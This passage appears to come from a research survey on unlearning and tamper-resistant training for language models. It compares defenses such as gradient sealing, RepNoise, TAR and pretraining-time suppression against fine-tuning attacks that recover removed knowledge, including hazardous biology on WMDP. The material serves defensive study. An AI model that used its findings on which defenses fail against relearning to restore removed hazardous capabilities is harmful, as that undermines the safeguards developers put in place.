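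A preliminary experiment tested whether the activation channels involved in learning some examples predict those involved in learning others. The channels that changed most while a model learned one set of facts about invented authors also tended to change most while it learned other facts about them (rank correlation 0.617). Fully blocking the gradients through the top 10% of channels reduced later learning by about 24%, so these channels mattered, but most of the learning took place without them.

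The main test on TOFU started with models that had never seen 20 of its invented authors. The undefended model is therefore a true oracle, and comparing it with a defended model directly tests whether the defense makes the material harder to learn. The researchers used some facts about those authors for the defense and then fine-tuned the models on other facts about them. The table gives the extraction strength, in percent, on the fine-tuned facts after five passes. RepNoise is an older defense that adds noise to a model's internal representations of unwanted material.

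| Model | No defense | RepNoise | NPO | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 92.9 |

Gradient sealing usually did better than the other defenses, but it was only modestly better than no defense on four models and no better on two, including the largest. When the defense used the same facts as the later fine-tuning, the score on Qwen3.5-9B fell to 45.1. This suggests that the protection in that model didn't extend well to facts the defense hadn't used.

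More detailed measurements on Qwen3.5-2B help explain the small effect. Sealing reduced the average slope of the selected gates by only about 24% on the forbidden material, which is far from closing them. The sealed model's advantage over the other defenses also narrowed as fine-tuning continued. Li, Wang and colleagues note that it started with a lower score, so the curves don't show that it learned more slowly throughout.

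On WMDP, where Zephyr-7B already had the knowledge, the sealed model scored 34.1% on the biology questions after 125 steps of fine-tuning, and the RMU model scored 34.8%. The RMU score suggests that the test was too weak to tell the methods apart, since Łucki and colleagues had brought another RMU version of the same model above 60% with only ten examples of general biology.

### Training against simulated attacks

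Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them. One version, TAR, added no resistance in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. TAR resembles sharpness-aware minimization, but it simulates a series of training steps instead of a single small change to the weights.

A real attacker, however, can train for longer or with different settings. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR because it was delicate and required a lot of computation. They cite two earlier evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the models' text less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

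Two other defenses, sharpness-aware minimization and RepNoise, also lost much of their effect in Lee and colleagues' Korean and arithmetic experiments when relearning increased from 40 steps to 500. UNDO kept more of its effect, which suggests that removing inherited structure is more durable than protecting it against relearning.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtered models by training them on false documents about the unwanted biology. The documents seemed to slow later learning slightly, but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the biology scores. They may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

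### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, obtained a larger effect by combining data filtering with suppression during training. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with medicine as the unwanted subject. Their filter removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one gradient-ascent step on some of the removed documents.

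The table shows how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of biomedical text, each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on new PubMed text. The last two methods started from the same document filter.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
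| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression raised the resources required to about 20 times those for document filtering. If the filtered model approximates an oracle, the ratio to the oracle is also about 20. The suppressed model's loss on general text changed very little, so it had not collapsed, but it did somewhat worse than the filtered model on biology questions.

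Applying gradient ascent after training often ruins a model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less harm here because ordinary pretraining continues to support useful predictions between the suppression steps. On their smallest model, gradient ascent gave a better balance than the six alternative losses they tested.

The optimizer also mattered. Optimizers such as AdamW use a running record of past gradients. When suppression and ordinary training shared one record, medical loss before fine-tuning was far higher than with separate records, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of relearning. Sharing a record also made the model much worse at predicting biology text.

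Even the most resistant model reached the target loss after about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in its pretraining. This seems to conflict with the results for Shilov and colleagues' filtered models, which needed at least 85 million tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues' models, which resisted 300 million. The choice of target probably explains part of the difference. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model the style of biomedical papers, which the unfiltered comparison model never practiced, so the model can reach the target loss before it has learned much medicine. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the comparison model and the fine-tuning data both used Wikipedia articles.

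Glarou and Jaggi's medical question benchmarks partly address this. The suppressed models still scored lower than the filtered ones after longer fine-tuning, but ended up scoring about the same as models trained using token filtering. Suppression therefore did more than delay learning a style, though the twentyfold figure may overstate its effect on medical knowledge.

### Knowledge that a model can work out again

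Removing a fact may seem impossible if the model can infer it from knowledge it keeps. For example, a model that can add can work out that $7 \times 8 = 56$ by adding eight sevens. Making the weights useless for this calculation requires removing addition too.

The information-based definition of removal makes the problem precise. Let $Y$ be the fact to remove and $X$ the retained knowledge from which it follows. If the weights $U$ still determine $X$, they also determine $Y$, so

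$$I(U, Y) = H(Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the full uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone looks at the weights. By this measure, none of the fact has gone. Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by testing facts that nobody could infer from one another.

*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that if a prompt describes the forgotten knowledge to a model, the model may act as if it had never forgotten it. The paper concludes that even exact unlearning can't control what a model does and that developers also need to filter content during use. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with abstracts supports this.

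Removal should instead be judged by how much work a model must do to regain the capability. Mutual information ignores the work needed to get from $X$ to $Y$. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the oracle could add and subtract, and multiplication and division follow from those operations in principle. Yet it learned to multiply and divide much more slowly than the unlearned models did.

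An oracle also keeps the knowledge it could use to infer the missing fact, so the amount of training it needs to learn that fact already reflects any help from inference. An unlearned model can therefore need as much training as the oracle, a ratio of 1, even when the fact can be inferred. It only has to lose the extra advantage it gained from learning the fact directly.

This answers the objection to removal as a goal, but not the practical concern. If the oracle itself can easily learn or infer the material, matching it gives little protection. A developer would then have to remove some of the supporting knowledge too. Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter did this by removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology. The model learned less biology but was also worse at the related subjects.
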